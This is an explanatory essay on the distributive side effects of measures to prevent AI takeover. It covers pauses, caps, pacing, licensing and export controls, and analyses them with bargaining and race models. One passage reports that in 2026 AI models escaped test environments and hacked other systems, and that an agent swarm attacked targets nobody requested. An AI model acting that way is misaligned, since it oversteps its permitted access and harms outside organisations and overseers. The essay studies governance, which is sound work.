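# Distributive side effects of measures meant to prevent AI takeover

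## Why a shared danger was expected to make agreement easy

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over the world against human wishes, in a way that humans cannot reverse. Estimates of the danger differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, puts the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*, CNN). Others think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds machines much smarter than people. To lower the risk, scientists, companies and governments have proposed pausing training, capping computing power, licensing developers and controlling chip sales.

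Measures like these also affect competition between companies and between states. A pause that stops the leading company gives its competitors time to catch up. A licence that costs several million dollars is a minor expense for a large company but may put a start-up out of business. A distributive side effect is a change of this sort in the relative position of companies, states or groups, caused by a measure adopted for safety. Some advocates of restraint have counted on agreement coming easily because everybody loses from a takeover, so nobody should object to preventing one. But if the measures themselves benefit some parties and harm others, the parties may still fight over their shares, meaning the part of AI's future benefits or influence that each expects to hold if no takeover happens.

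### The shared-interest argument

Written out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A takeover is a loss for every human party. Each company, state and group would lose whatever it hoped to get from AI.
2. Nobody gains by letting someone else cause one. An AI system beyond human control does not spare the country next door.
3. Preventing a takeover therefore divides nobody.
4. So agreement needs only information, to make every party understand the danger, and verification, to let each party check that the others comply.

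At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton argued that countries would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quoted him as saying, "People cooperate when interests are aligned." All countries want to prevent a takeover, he reasoned, so any country that found a good way to do it would happily share it. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, a news report on the speech, says he thought cooperation unlikely on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons and fake videos that manipulate public opinion. States use these tools on one another. When one government acquires a better cyberweapon, its target becomes less safe, so the two have little to agree on, whereas both would lose if an AI escaped everyone's control.

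Hinton chose a favourable example, though. He was talking about research results, and a country can share a method for building harmless AI and still have it, but if it stops training models it gives up time it may not get back.

Scientists from rival countries have signed statements in the same spirit. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023, bring together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. In their Beijing statement of March 2024, reproduced in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Six months later in Venice, the group warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic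 for all of humanity, according to *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in the magazine Noema. At its 2026 meeting in London, the group asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and named loss of control as a challenge further ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

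The Venice phrase "global public good" supports the claim that everyone gains from safety, but does little to show that agreement comes easily. In economics, a public good is something that one party can enjoy without leaving less for the rest, and that nobody can keep from the others. Safety from takeover fits that description well. But economists expect people to supply too little of a public good, because each would rather leave the others to provide it.

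Some national leaders now talk this way too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". "Control" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech thinks Xi probably did mean AI systems going wrong. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, in a 10 Downing Street statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Donald Trump, by contrast, posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If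 the shared-interest argument is right, a refusal like his comes from a lack of information, and better evidence should change his mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of this argument. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no nation that understood the threat would reject one. In their view, nobody is close to being able to steer a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so building one would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government convinced of this would therefore have good reason to help enforce a ban and none to race. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them, because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust.

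Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence if its government saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, but many people who fear a takeover are less certain of extinction, and Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is much closer to the odds in this example than to certain death. The argument that shared danger makes agreement easy is nearly conclusive for someone who believes that a race ends in extinction, since a larger share is worth nothing to the dead, but it weakens as the perceived risk falls. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect information and verification to be enough. Some rulers may stay unconvinced, and the two propose that a coalition of great powers deter those rulers, with military force if necessary.

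### One goal, several means

Even if everyone wants to avoid an AI takeover, governments have to choose how to prevent one, and that choice can divide people. Two measures may lower the risk equally but leave different companies or countries ahead. A party that would accept either one over nothing still has a reason to hold out for the one that suits it, which makes the choice a bargaining problem. Hinton sees a similar gap between goal and means in industry. In *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he told NDTV that companies say they want regulation but on the whole reject any particular regulation that anyone suggests.

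Countries outside the race have their own complaint. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* argues that all humanity will share the risks of superintelligence, while the benefits will go to the United States, China or both. On this view, whoever gets there first will make sure that nobody can follow, as the first nuclear powers did with non-proliferation treaties. Hinton drew on the same history for the opposite purpose, comparing cooperation against AI takeover to Soviet-American work on non-proliferation. Both readings have some merit, since limiting the spread of nuclear weapons reduced a danger to everyone and also kept those weapons in few hands.

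A 2023 debate about pausing AI is a small example of people sharing the fear but disagreeing about the remedy. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, invited forecasters, activists and others concerned with the long-term future to take part. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, everyone involved thought AI dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one could work, or whether it would do any good. Several objections concerned who would gain a competitive advantage. Critics argued that China would catch up if America paused and China did not, and that the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to obey, and so to fall behind. Quintin Pope opposed any regulation that would concentrate AI in a few big, supposedly safer corporations, and said he would support rules that helped small laboratories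 catch up.

The debate is weaker evidence against the shared-interest argument than it looks. David Manheim, who took part, came away convinced that the great majority of the differences were about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what humans intend) to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would change their minds if specific systems proved safe. Such disagreement comes from a lack of information, which the argument already allows for. The worry about who catches up is different because it would remain even if everyone had perfect information.

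### The measures in dispute

The proposals come in six main kinds.

- A freeze halts every developer at its present level. "Pause" usually means a freeze for a limited time, though people use the word loosely.
- A cap sets a fixed upper limit on capability or computing power. Developers below the limit may still approach it.
- Pacing slows the rate of capability gains without stopping them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it as making companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.
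- A licence makes a regulator's permission a condition of training or releasing a model, much as the US Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before its sale.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Laws count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer.
- A chip export control forbids or restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to particular countries.

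Most serious plans combine several of these measures. Participants in the 2023 debate pictured a successful pause as a ban on models trained with more computation than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Smaller models would have been unrestricted or regulated by an agency like the FDA. Governments would have monitored high-performance chips at home and refused to export them to countries that did not join. The plan therefore included a computation threshold, export controls and possibly licensing, each of which would have affected different people.

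### Side effects, transfers, capture and pretext

People who dislike a safety measure's effect on their own position tend to accuse its supporters of wanting that effect, and sometimes they are right. A change in relative positions is a side effect if the supporters would have adopted the same measure without that change.

An intended transfer openly fails the test, because its supporters say they want to move an advantage from one party to another, as when a treaty pays a state for giving something up. In regulatory capture, regulated companies steer the rules or the regulator to their own benefit. Some safety rule might well have existed without their influence, but in a different form. With a safety pretext, there is little or no safety motive, and the talk of danger hides another aim.

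Critics made both of the latter charges in 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because, he said, its demands impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and small makers of custom models cannot. If he is right about the costs, he has shown a distributive side effect, but to show capture he would also need evidence that the companies shaped the rules to burden their rivals. The investor Michael Burry made a charge closer to pretext. According to NDTV, he suggested that AI companies are using the alarm either to hide a slowdown in their progress or to inflate their valuations before they sell shares to the public.

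Export controls are the hardest case to classify. In the 2023 debate, they were discussed as a way to enforce a pause on governments that refused to join. The damage to those countries' AI industries would then be a means of enforcing safety. But a government may also impose export controls to keep a rival behind, in which case the damage is the purpose. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in a passage covering American chip controls and European regulation, described some developed economies' approaches as "beggar-thy-neighbor", a term for policies that enrich one country at another's expense. Governments rarely have a single motive, and a chip shortage affects a Chinese laboratory the same way whatever Washington's main motive was.

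### The baseline problem

Whether a measure has changed anyone's position depends on the baseline, which is the situation one compares it with. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and A's models are good enough at research to speed up A's own work, so that without intervention A would be twelve months ahead in a year. If a regulator freezes both companies for that year, A will still be six months ahead when the freeze ends. A will have lost nothing relative to today's positions, and B may well complain that the regulator has protected the leader. A can reply that it has lost half the lead it would have had without the freeze. Both companies have calculated correctly, but from different baselines.

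Anyone can measure today's positions, at least roughly, but using them as the baseline leaves out gains that a leader could reasonably expect. Using the outcome of a race that never happened requires a forecast, and each side can choose one that suits it. A race also carries a risk of takeover, which would make the lead worthless, so a leader who claims the full twelve months as its due is claiming too much.

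Amodei writes that a coordinated pacing strategy would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. This can be true relative to today's positions if everyone slows down equally. But it is doubtful relative to an unrestrained race, at least for any company that was pulling ahead, since that company might have widened its lead.

Between states, it is uncertain even which side a slowdown would favor. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Limits on those companies' computing power or methods would then take away a sizeable part of the American lead. If the companies merely delayed releasing their models, Chinese companies would have less to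 learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. An estimate of a slowdown's effect therefore cannot assume that Chinese companies would continue at their current pace, because that pace depends partly on American progress.

### From hypothesis to policy in 2026

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems, and in early August Meta disclosed that one of its agents had hacked another organisation, Egan reported. Amodei gave two reasons for a slower pace: the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. His essay came out on 12 September, and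 over nine hours that day the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November Amodei asked for binding legislation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The rivals had by then publicly agreed on the danger and the general direction, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, as Ya Libnan observed.

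## How parties that all fear takeover can still disagree over terms

Game theorists use a story about two friends to illustrate the bargaining problem between parties that want to act together but prefer different measures. The friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the other's favourite together than their own favourite alone, and they have to choose without consulting each other. MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*, which uses the game's older name, gives the payoffs below, with the Bach lover's first in each pair.

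| | Stravinsky lover goes to Bach | Stravinsky lover goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach lover goes to Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bach lover goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both friends to go to Bach, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own choice. It is also an equilibrium for both to go to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses at random, going to their own favourite three times out of five. They then miss each other 52 percent of the time and average a payoff of 1.2 each, which is worse than the 2 that a friend gets from meeting at the concert they like less.

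*How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light* (Farrell, 2024) calls this a mixed-motive coordination game, because the players gain by coordinating but have different interests in how they do it. Farrell recalls that Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think. If both friends prefer either concert to none, the one who minds a night alone less is likely to choose the music.

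The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the game to two AI developers who want to stop their future systems from fighting each other. Conflict between AI systems is a different danger from takeover, but the developers' problem has the same structure. If one developer moves first and the other sees it, the second does best to follow, so they coordinate on the first mover's terms. If they move at the same time, as in a close race, they may fail to coordinate. If they play repeatedly, each may give up coordination for a round or two in the hope of getting its preferred terms later.

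### Distribution, information and time

An agreement lies on the Pareto frontier if no change to it could help one party without hurting another. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner (1991) studied international rules for broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from space). He concluded that states were mostly arguing over which point on the frontier to choose, rather than overlooking deals that would have helped everyone, and that their relative power explained much of what happened. States never created common rules for broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on principles. They did create rules for radio frequencies, where no state could settle the division alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. Preventing takeover looks more like dividing up the radio spectrum,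 at least if no state can stop all the others from building dangerous AI.

Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, added uncertainty to the game. His players do not know whether they want different outcomes or the same one, and each has some private evidence about it. They would benefit from pooling their evidence, but a player who hopes for a particular outcome has a reason to misreport. Morrow concluded that problems of distribution and information interfere with each other, and that an arrangement can solve one of them but not both. If the players let a leader choose for everyone, for example, they settle who gives way, but the follower then withholds information that the leader could use against it.

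Information and verification may not be enough for parties to agree on how to prevent takeover. AI companies know more than anyone else about how their own models misbehave, but a company whose evidence supports a measure that would make it lose its lead has a motive to keep that evidence vague. Its rivals have a motive to discount whatever it does publish.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides every international agreement into two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. Enforcement resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating on a cooperative partner but both lose if both cheat. Political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more future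 cooperation to lose. Fearon accepted this for enforcement but showed that expecting a long relationship can make bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for good terms when a deal will last longer.

In his model, two states prefer different deals and each holds out until one of them concedes, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Let x − y be the yearly difference between a state's preferred deal and the alternative, and let r be the rate at which both states discount the future. Winning is then worth (x − y)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. If c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and they do not settle at once, the average delay is

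(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon sets the yearly difference at 1, both costs at 5 and the discount rate at 10 percent. With these values, the average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average delay is five years. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium. The model also allows only two deals. Fearon acknowledges that when states can split the difference in many ways, bargaining theory has no clear result about delay, though standoffs remain possible.

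His historical evidence, which he calls preliminary, includes a case in which both sides had reason to fear catastrophe. American officials in the 1950s knew that the nuclear arms race was costly. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and advised against giving up this bargaining power for little in return. He was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected the Soviets to back down first. In the early 1960s, satellites made it possible to count missiles from space, which made verification much easier. The negotiators of the first strategic arms treaty then focused on which missiles to count and which side would make concessions.

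Parties have much more reason to hold out for better terms on a licensing system that might last for decades than on a six-week delay to a training run. Fearon points out, in discussing world trade talks, that states bargain hardest over rules they expect to bind them. When they doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement, he expects them to sign something vague or not to bargain seriously. That helps explain why a principle such as "humans must always retain control over AI" attracts support more easily than any rule that would put it into practice.

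### A model of when a party accepts a measure

Suppose that a takeover is worth 0 to every party and that, if it never happens, each party receives its share. A party with share s that puts the probability of takeover at p then expects (1 − p)s. A safety measure changes the probability to p′ and the share to s′. The party accepts the measure if (1 − p′)s′ is at least as large as (1 − p)s, or in other words if

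s′/s ≥ (1 − p)/(1 − p′).

The right-hand side is the chance of escaping takeover without the measure, divided by the chance with it. The more a measure reduces the danger, the smaller this ratio becomes and the more of its share a party will give up.

Suppose a leader expects 60 percent of the benefits of AI and a follower expects 40 percent. Both put the risk of takeover at 20 percent, and both think that either of two measures would cut it to 5 percent. Since either measure would raise the chance of avoiding takeover from 80 to 95 percent, each party accepts a measure that leaves it at least about 84.2 percent (0.80/0.95) of its original share. The leader therefore needs about 50.5 percent of the total. The follower needs about 33.7 percent, so it refuses any measure that gives the leader more than about 66.3 percent.

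One measure, a freeze, stops the follower from catching up and leaves the shares at 70/30. The other, a cap, lets the follower catch up, so the shares become 50/50. The table gives each party's expected payoff.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No measure, 20% risk | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| Freeze, 5% risk, shares 70/30 | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Cap, 5% risk, shares 50/50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| No measure, 50% risk | 30.0 | 20.0 |

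At a starting risk of 20 percent, the follower refuses the freeze and the leader refuses the cap, by half a point. The race therefore continues, even though both parties fear takeover and understand the danger, and either measure would have raised their combined payoff from 80 to 95.

If the starting risk rises to 50 percent, the parties need to keep only 52.6 percent of their original shares, so both accept either measure. They still disagree over which to adopt, because the leader prefers the freeze and the follower prefers the cap. Like the two concertgoers, each would rather have the other's choice than no agreement.

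Governments could disagree over terms even if they were certain that racing would lead to AI takeover. Each would then be better off with any share under a ban than with racing, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but could still prefer one ban to another.

The range of leader's shares that both parties accept is (p − p′)/(1 − p′) wide, or about 16 percentage points at a starting risk of 20 percent and 47 points at 50 percent. The original shares do not affect this width. So if the parties agree about the risks and about what each would get without a measure, some division of the benefits always satisfies both, such as keeping the original 60/40 split. They fail to agree because a freeze or a cap produces its own division, which they may have no good way of adjusting afterwards.

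### When the parties expect different things

Real parties rarely agree about the probabilities. Suppose the leader thinks the measure would cut the risk from only 10 percent to 5 percent, while the follower still thinks it would cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. Because the leader is less worried about takeover, it will give up less to prevent it, and now demands at least 56.8 percent of the total instead of 50.5 percent. The follower's limit has not changed, so a deal is still possible, but the deals that were best for the follower no longer are.

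Fearon similarly found that, among states in general, the state that loses less without an agreement holds out longer and tends to get its way. This gives a frightened party a motive to hide its fear. A leader who privately put the risk at 50 percent would settle for 31.6 percent of the benefits, but could insist on 50.5 percent by claiming to put the risk at 20 percent. In a version of Fearon's model where neither state knows how much the other loses without an agreement, they hold out to show that they lose little, so both suffer a delay that neither wanted. A government's statements playing down the risk of takeover are therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

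Different beliefs can also rule out a deal, but only if a party thinks the measure would raise the risk of takeover. Some critics of a pause in 2023 worried that only the careful companies would obey it. Suppose a leader shares this worry and believes a measure would therefore raise the risk from 5 to 10 percent. To compensate for the added risk, it would demand 63.3 percent of the benefits. If the follower thinks the measure has no effect on the risk, it will insist on keeping its 40 percent, and the two demands add up to more than 100 percent.

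Optimism about winning can also prevent agreement. In the original example, where the measure cuts the risk of takeover from 20 to 5 percent, suppose that both parties expect to win 60 percent of the benefits in an unrestrained race. Each then demands at least 50.5 percent, so no division satisfies both. They may agree about the danger and the effect of the measure and disagree only about who would win the race, which is the baseline problem again.

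Parties can find it easier to agree, though, if they admit that they do not know who will win. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that present-day developers may reach agreement more easily than their better-informed successors, because they cannot tell which arrangement would favour them but can be fairly sure that conflict would be bad. In the example, if each party thinks it is equally likely to lead or follow, it expects an average share of 50 percent under both the freeze and the cap, so it has no reason to argue for either. This suggests agreeing early, before anyone knows the ranking. The argument is weaker once outsiders can estimate the gap between American and Chinese companies in months.

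### Concern for relative position

A party in the model cares only about its own payoff, but some scholars of international relations think that states also care how much their rivals gain. In a debate that Joseph Grieco framed in 1988, scholars argued over whether states turn down deals that would benefit them because a rival would benefit more. Under Fearon's strict definition, this "relative-gains problem" blocks a deal only if a state fears that its rival will use the extra gains to threaten or extort it later, and the two cannot divide the gains in a way that leaves their bargaining power unchanged.

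Duncan Snidal objected that people who believed in the problem had never explained why states could not find such a division. Grieco replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible that they would routinely bargain the difficulty away. Fearon mostly sided with the critics. In Grieco's case, American and European talks on trade barriers, he found governments bargaining hard for a better deal but little sign that they feared military threats or extortion from each other. He did not dismiss the problem, but classed it as a failure of commitment, because a state cannot bind itself not to use its new strength. He noted that Robert Powell had analysed such problems formally.

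The fear is more plausible for AI than for trade barriers, since a lead in AI might turn into military power. If so, the acceptance condition should use the share a party expects to hold after its rival has used every advantage, including the power to break promises. A follower that is promised 40 percent but expects to end up with 30 will behave as if it had been offered 30.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race and includes hostility between rivals. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

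A disaster is worth 0 to everyone and a team's own success is worth 1. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, this formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and enmity of one half, the chance is zero. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leading team gives up safety when it sees a rival close behind.

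Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows that a disaster would be equally bad for all of them and exactly how its own carelessness adds to the danger, yet the teams still cut corners. That counts against the idea that understanding a common danger is enough to make parties act safely. But the teams in the model cannot negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a remedy, so the model is better evidence that races are dangerous than that they are hard to end.

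Their result also exposes a weakness in the simple acceptance model, which assumes that the shares don't affect the risk left after a measure. Enmity measures how much a team loses when somebody else wins. An agreement that leaves the losers with very little gives them more reason to cheat. Fearon reached the related conclusion that evenly split deals between equally powerful states are the easiest to enforce, because a state with poor terms is more tempted to break them. A 70/30 freeze might therefore reduce the risk by less than a 50/50 cap, even if the two looked equally safe as written.

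### More than two parties

Adding parties can make bargaining quicker. A state that holds out against several others risks being left out of a deal, and Fearon shows that this risk makes holding out less attractive. During negotiations on Europe's single market, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form their own free trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled.

The threat of being left out works less well against a country that can build frontier AI. Exclusion from a free trade area would have hurt mainly Britain, but a country outside an AI agreement may go on training models that endanger everyone. The few countries that can build such models may therefore each have something close to a veto, while the others are easy to leave out and have little leverage over the terms.

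Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled a movement whose members all have a veto. The danger they had in mind is more gradual than a sudden takeover: AI replaces human work until people have lost their economic and political bargaining power. A movement that resists this fights one that promotes it, in a series of battles that move a front line back and forth. Either side may consist of several separate groups, and a larger group has a better chance of winning a battle. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent a movement does best when it is completely united. But uniting costs each member something up front, and any member can prevent it. A member agrees only if

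b/(eʳ − 1) × (q₁ − q₀) ≥ c,

where b is its benefit from victory in each period, r its discount rate, c its cost of uniting, and q₀ and q₁ the movement's chances of victory before and after. (The e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity.)

Under Park and Tegmark's formula, a movement of two groups facing a single opponent twice as strong has a 24 percent chance of victory if it stays divided and 33 percent if it unites. A group will agree to unite only if it values victory at least 10.5 times as much as what it gives up by uniting. If the group believes that the opponent is a hundred times as strong, uniting raises the chance only from about 0.5 to 1 percent, and the group must value victory about 200 times as much as what it gives up.

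Park and Tegmark call such a member defeatist. They also predict that members will refuse to unite if they are myopic, naive about the harm ahead, complacent about the opponent's strength, or "collaborationist", meaning they expect to gain if the other side wins. Better information could correct most of these mistakes, which supports the shared-interest argument. But members in this model can only accept or reject one kind of unity. They never choose between versions that favour different groups, so the model cannot show whether a dispute over shares would divide them.

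The two models also differ on the effect of patience. In Park and Tegmark's model, patient members are more willing to give something up for unity now, because they value what it brings later. In Fearon's, patient states hold out longer for better terms. Both effects are likely to occur in practice. A government that cares about the next fifty years will want an agreement on AI more than a short-sighted one would, and will also care more about its terms.

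### Holding out while the danger grows

In Fearon's model, each year without agreement does the same harm, and no year is catastrophic. A race towards dangerous AI, however, might end the bargaining by destroying everything the parties were bargaining over. One might expect this risk to make them settle quickly.

How long each party will hold out for better terms depends on how fast the danger builds up. In the invented example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance of takeover each year until the parties agree. The follower can accept the freeze today, which is worth 28.5 to it, or wait for the leader to concede the cap, which is worth 47.5. If it were sure that the leader would eventually give way, it would be willing to wait almost ten years, by which time the chance that a takeover had already happened would be about 40 percent. The leader, if equally sure that the follower would give way,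 would wait about six and a half years for the freeze. The follower can hold out longer because it has proportionally more to gain. With a 50 percent chance of takeover each year, the limits shrink to about nine months for the follower and six for the leader.

These limits are generous, since nobody can be sure that a rival will concede, and a follower whose position worsens every year has less reason to wait. Still, a risk that most people would call intolerable can leave room for years of haggling. Trade negotiators often make their key concessions just before a deadline, as they did in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to run out. Negotiators on AI would have no such deadline, because nobody knows in advance how much delay will be too much.

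### Whether survival can be weighed against share

The acceptance condition assumes that a party can trade survival for a larger share of the benefits at a steady rate. A leader with a 60 percent share and a 20 percent risk of takeover would therefore also accept a 31 percent risk in return for a 70 percent share. Most people would be horrified by a government that made that bargain. A party that refuses on principle to trade survival for advantage will accept any measure that lowers the risk, whatever it does to that party's share. But if two measures are equally safe, it can still prefer the one that gives it a larger share.

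A less absolute objection is that extra wealth or influence matters less the more one has. The benefits of advanced AI might be so large that 50 percent of them is nearly as good as 60. Suppose that a share is worth its square root, so that four times the share is only twice as good. Then even at a starting risk of 20 percent, each party in the example needs to keep only about 71 percent of its original share, and both accept the 70/30 freeze and the 50/50 cap. Human psychology may also make agreement easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that people's dislike of losses and insensitivity to very large numbers will incline them to put avoiding a catastrophe ahead of competing for gains.

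But political influence may not behave like wealth. A state might think that below a certain share it could no longer defend itself, and that any influence it had left would be worthless. If the follower's threshold is 35 percent, the freeze gives it nothing it values, and it will prefer the race at any risk short of certain takeover. Armstrong and colleagues mention, but do not model, an even harder case in which teams hate each other so much that they would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

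A few people do not accept that a takeover would be worth nothing. Park and Tegmark quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, on succession by AI: "We should embrace it and prepare for it." Someone who agrees with him has no reason to give up any share to prevent a takeover. His view contradicts the premise that every human party loses in a takeover, though it would make little difference to a treaty if hardly anyone in power held it.

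The people who negotiate also expect a share of the benefits, which most of humanity does not. In the invented example, the leader rejects the cap because accepting it would reduce the leader's expected payoff from 48 to 47.5. For someone outside both parties who expects no share of the benefits, the refusal means a 20 percent risk of takeover instead of 5 percent.

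## Pauses and slowdowns: who keeps a lead and who catches up

In the invented example, the leader preferred a freeze and the follower preferred a cap. Although the exact shares were arbitrary, the preferences follow from the fact that a follower can keep improving under a cap but not under a freeze. People call both measures a "pause", so two companies can agree to pause AI without agreeing on whether the follower should be able to catch up.

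### One gap under four designs

Suppose a leading company is four months ahead of a follower, and both improve by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, on some index of capability. The leader is then 5 points ahead. The table compares four restraints, assuming that both companies obey them and neither learns from the other.

| Restraint | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 months |
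| Freeze | 5 | 4 months, counted from the day the freeze ends |
| Cap at the leader's present level | 0 after 4 months | none |
| Half speed for everyone | 5 | 8 months |
| 60-day delay for the leader alone | 2.5 | 2 months |
| 90-day delay for the leader alone | 1.3 | 1 month |

Under a freeze, the follower stays 5 points behind for as long as the freeze lasts, then needs four months to reach the leader's starting level. Under the cap, the follower reaches that level in four months, and the leader cannot prevent it. A higher cap lets the leader keep its lead for longer. If a regulator sets the cap 5 points above the leader's present level, the leader reaches it in four months and the follower in eight, so the leader keeps its whole lead for four months and loses it over the next four.

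Slowing every developer to half speed favors the leader even though the gap in points does not change, because each new ability stays exclusive to the leader for eight months instead of four. A start-up with enough money for six months could have matched the leader's present model at the old speed, but at half speed it goes bankrupt before it catches up.

Delaying only the leader shrinks its lead by about 2.5 points in 60 days and 3.7 points in 90, and eliminates it after 122 days.

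Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If two companies are two months apart, delaying the leader by 60 days brings them level, and delaying it by 90 days puts the follower ahead. Estimates of the gap differ, however. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A regulator who wanted to preserve or close a gap would first have to choose an index, and each company would have its own preference.

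The table also assumes that the follower keeps its old speed, but it might slow down if it depends on copying the leader, or speed up to use the opening. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, called Trust, both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints. If the follower in the table's example doubled its speed during a 60-day delay, it would gain 4.9 points and almost erase the lead.

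In that model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more. Better information could change such a belief, which gives the shared-interest argument some support, but it would not settle the choice between a freeze and a cap.

### The terms on offer to companies

Amodei has never asked for a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His September essay set out a three-step plan. The first two steps concerned companies, and the third concerned agreements with China.

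The first step is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They would have the same kind of access as employees, and would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether training methods and finished models are safe. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but rivals need them to know whether a developer has really slowed down.

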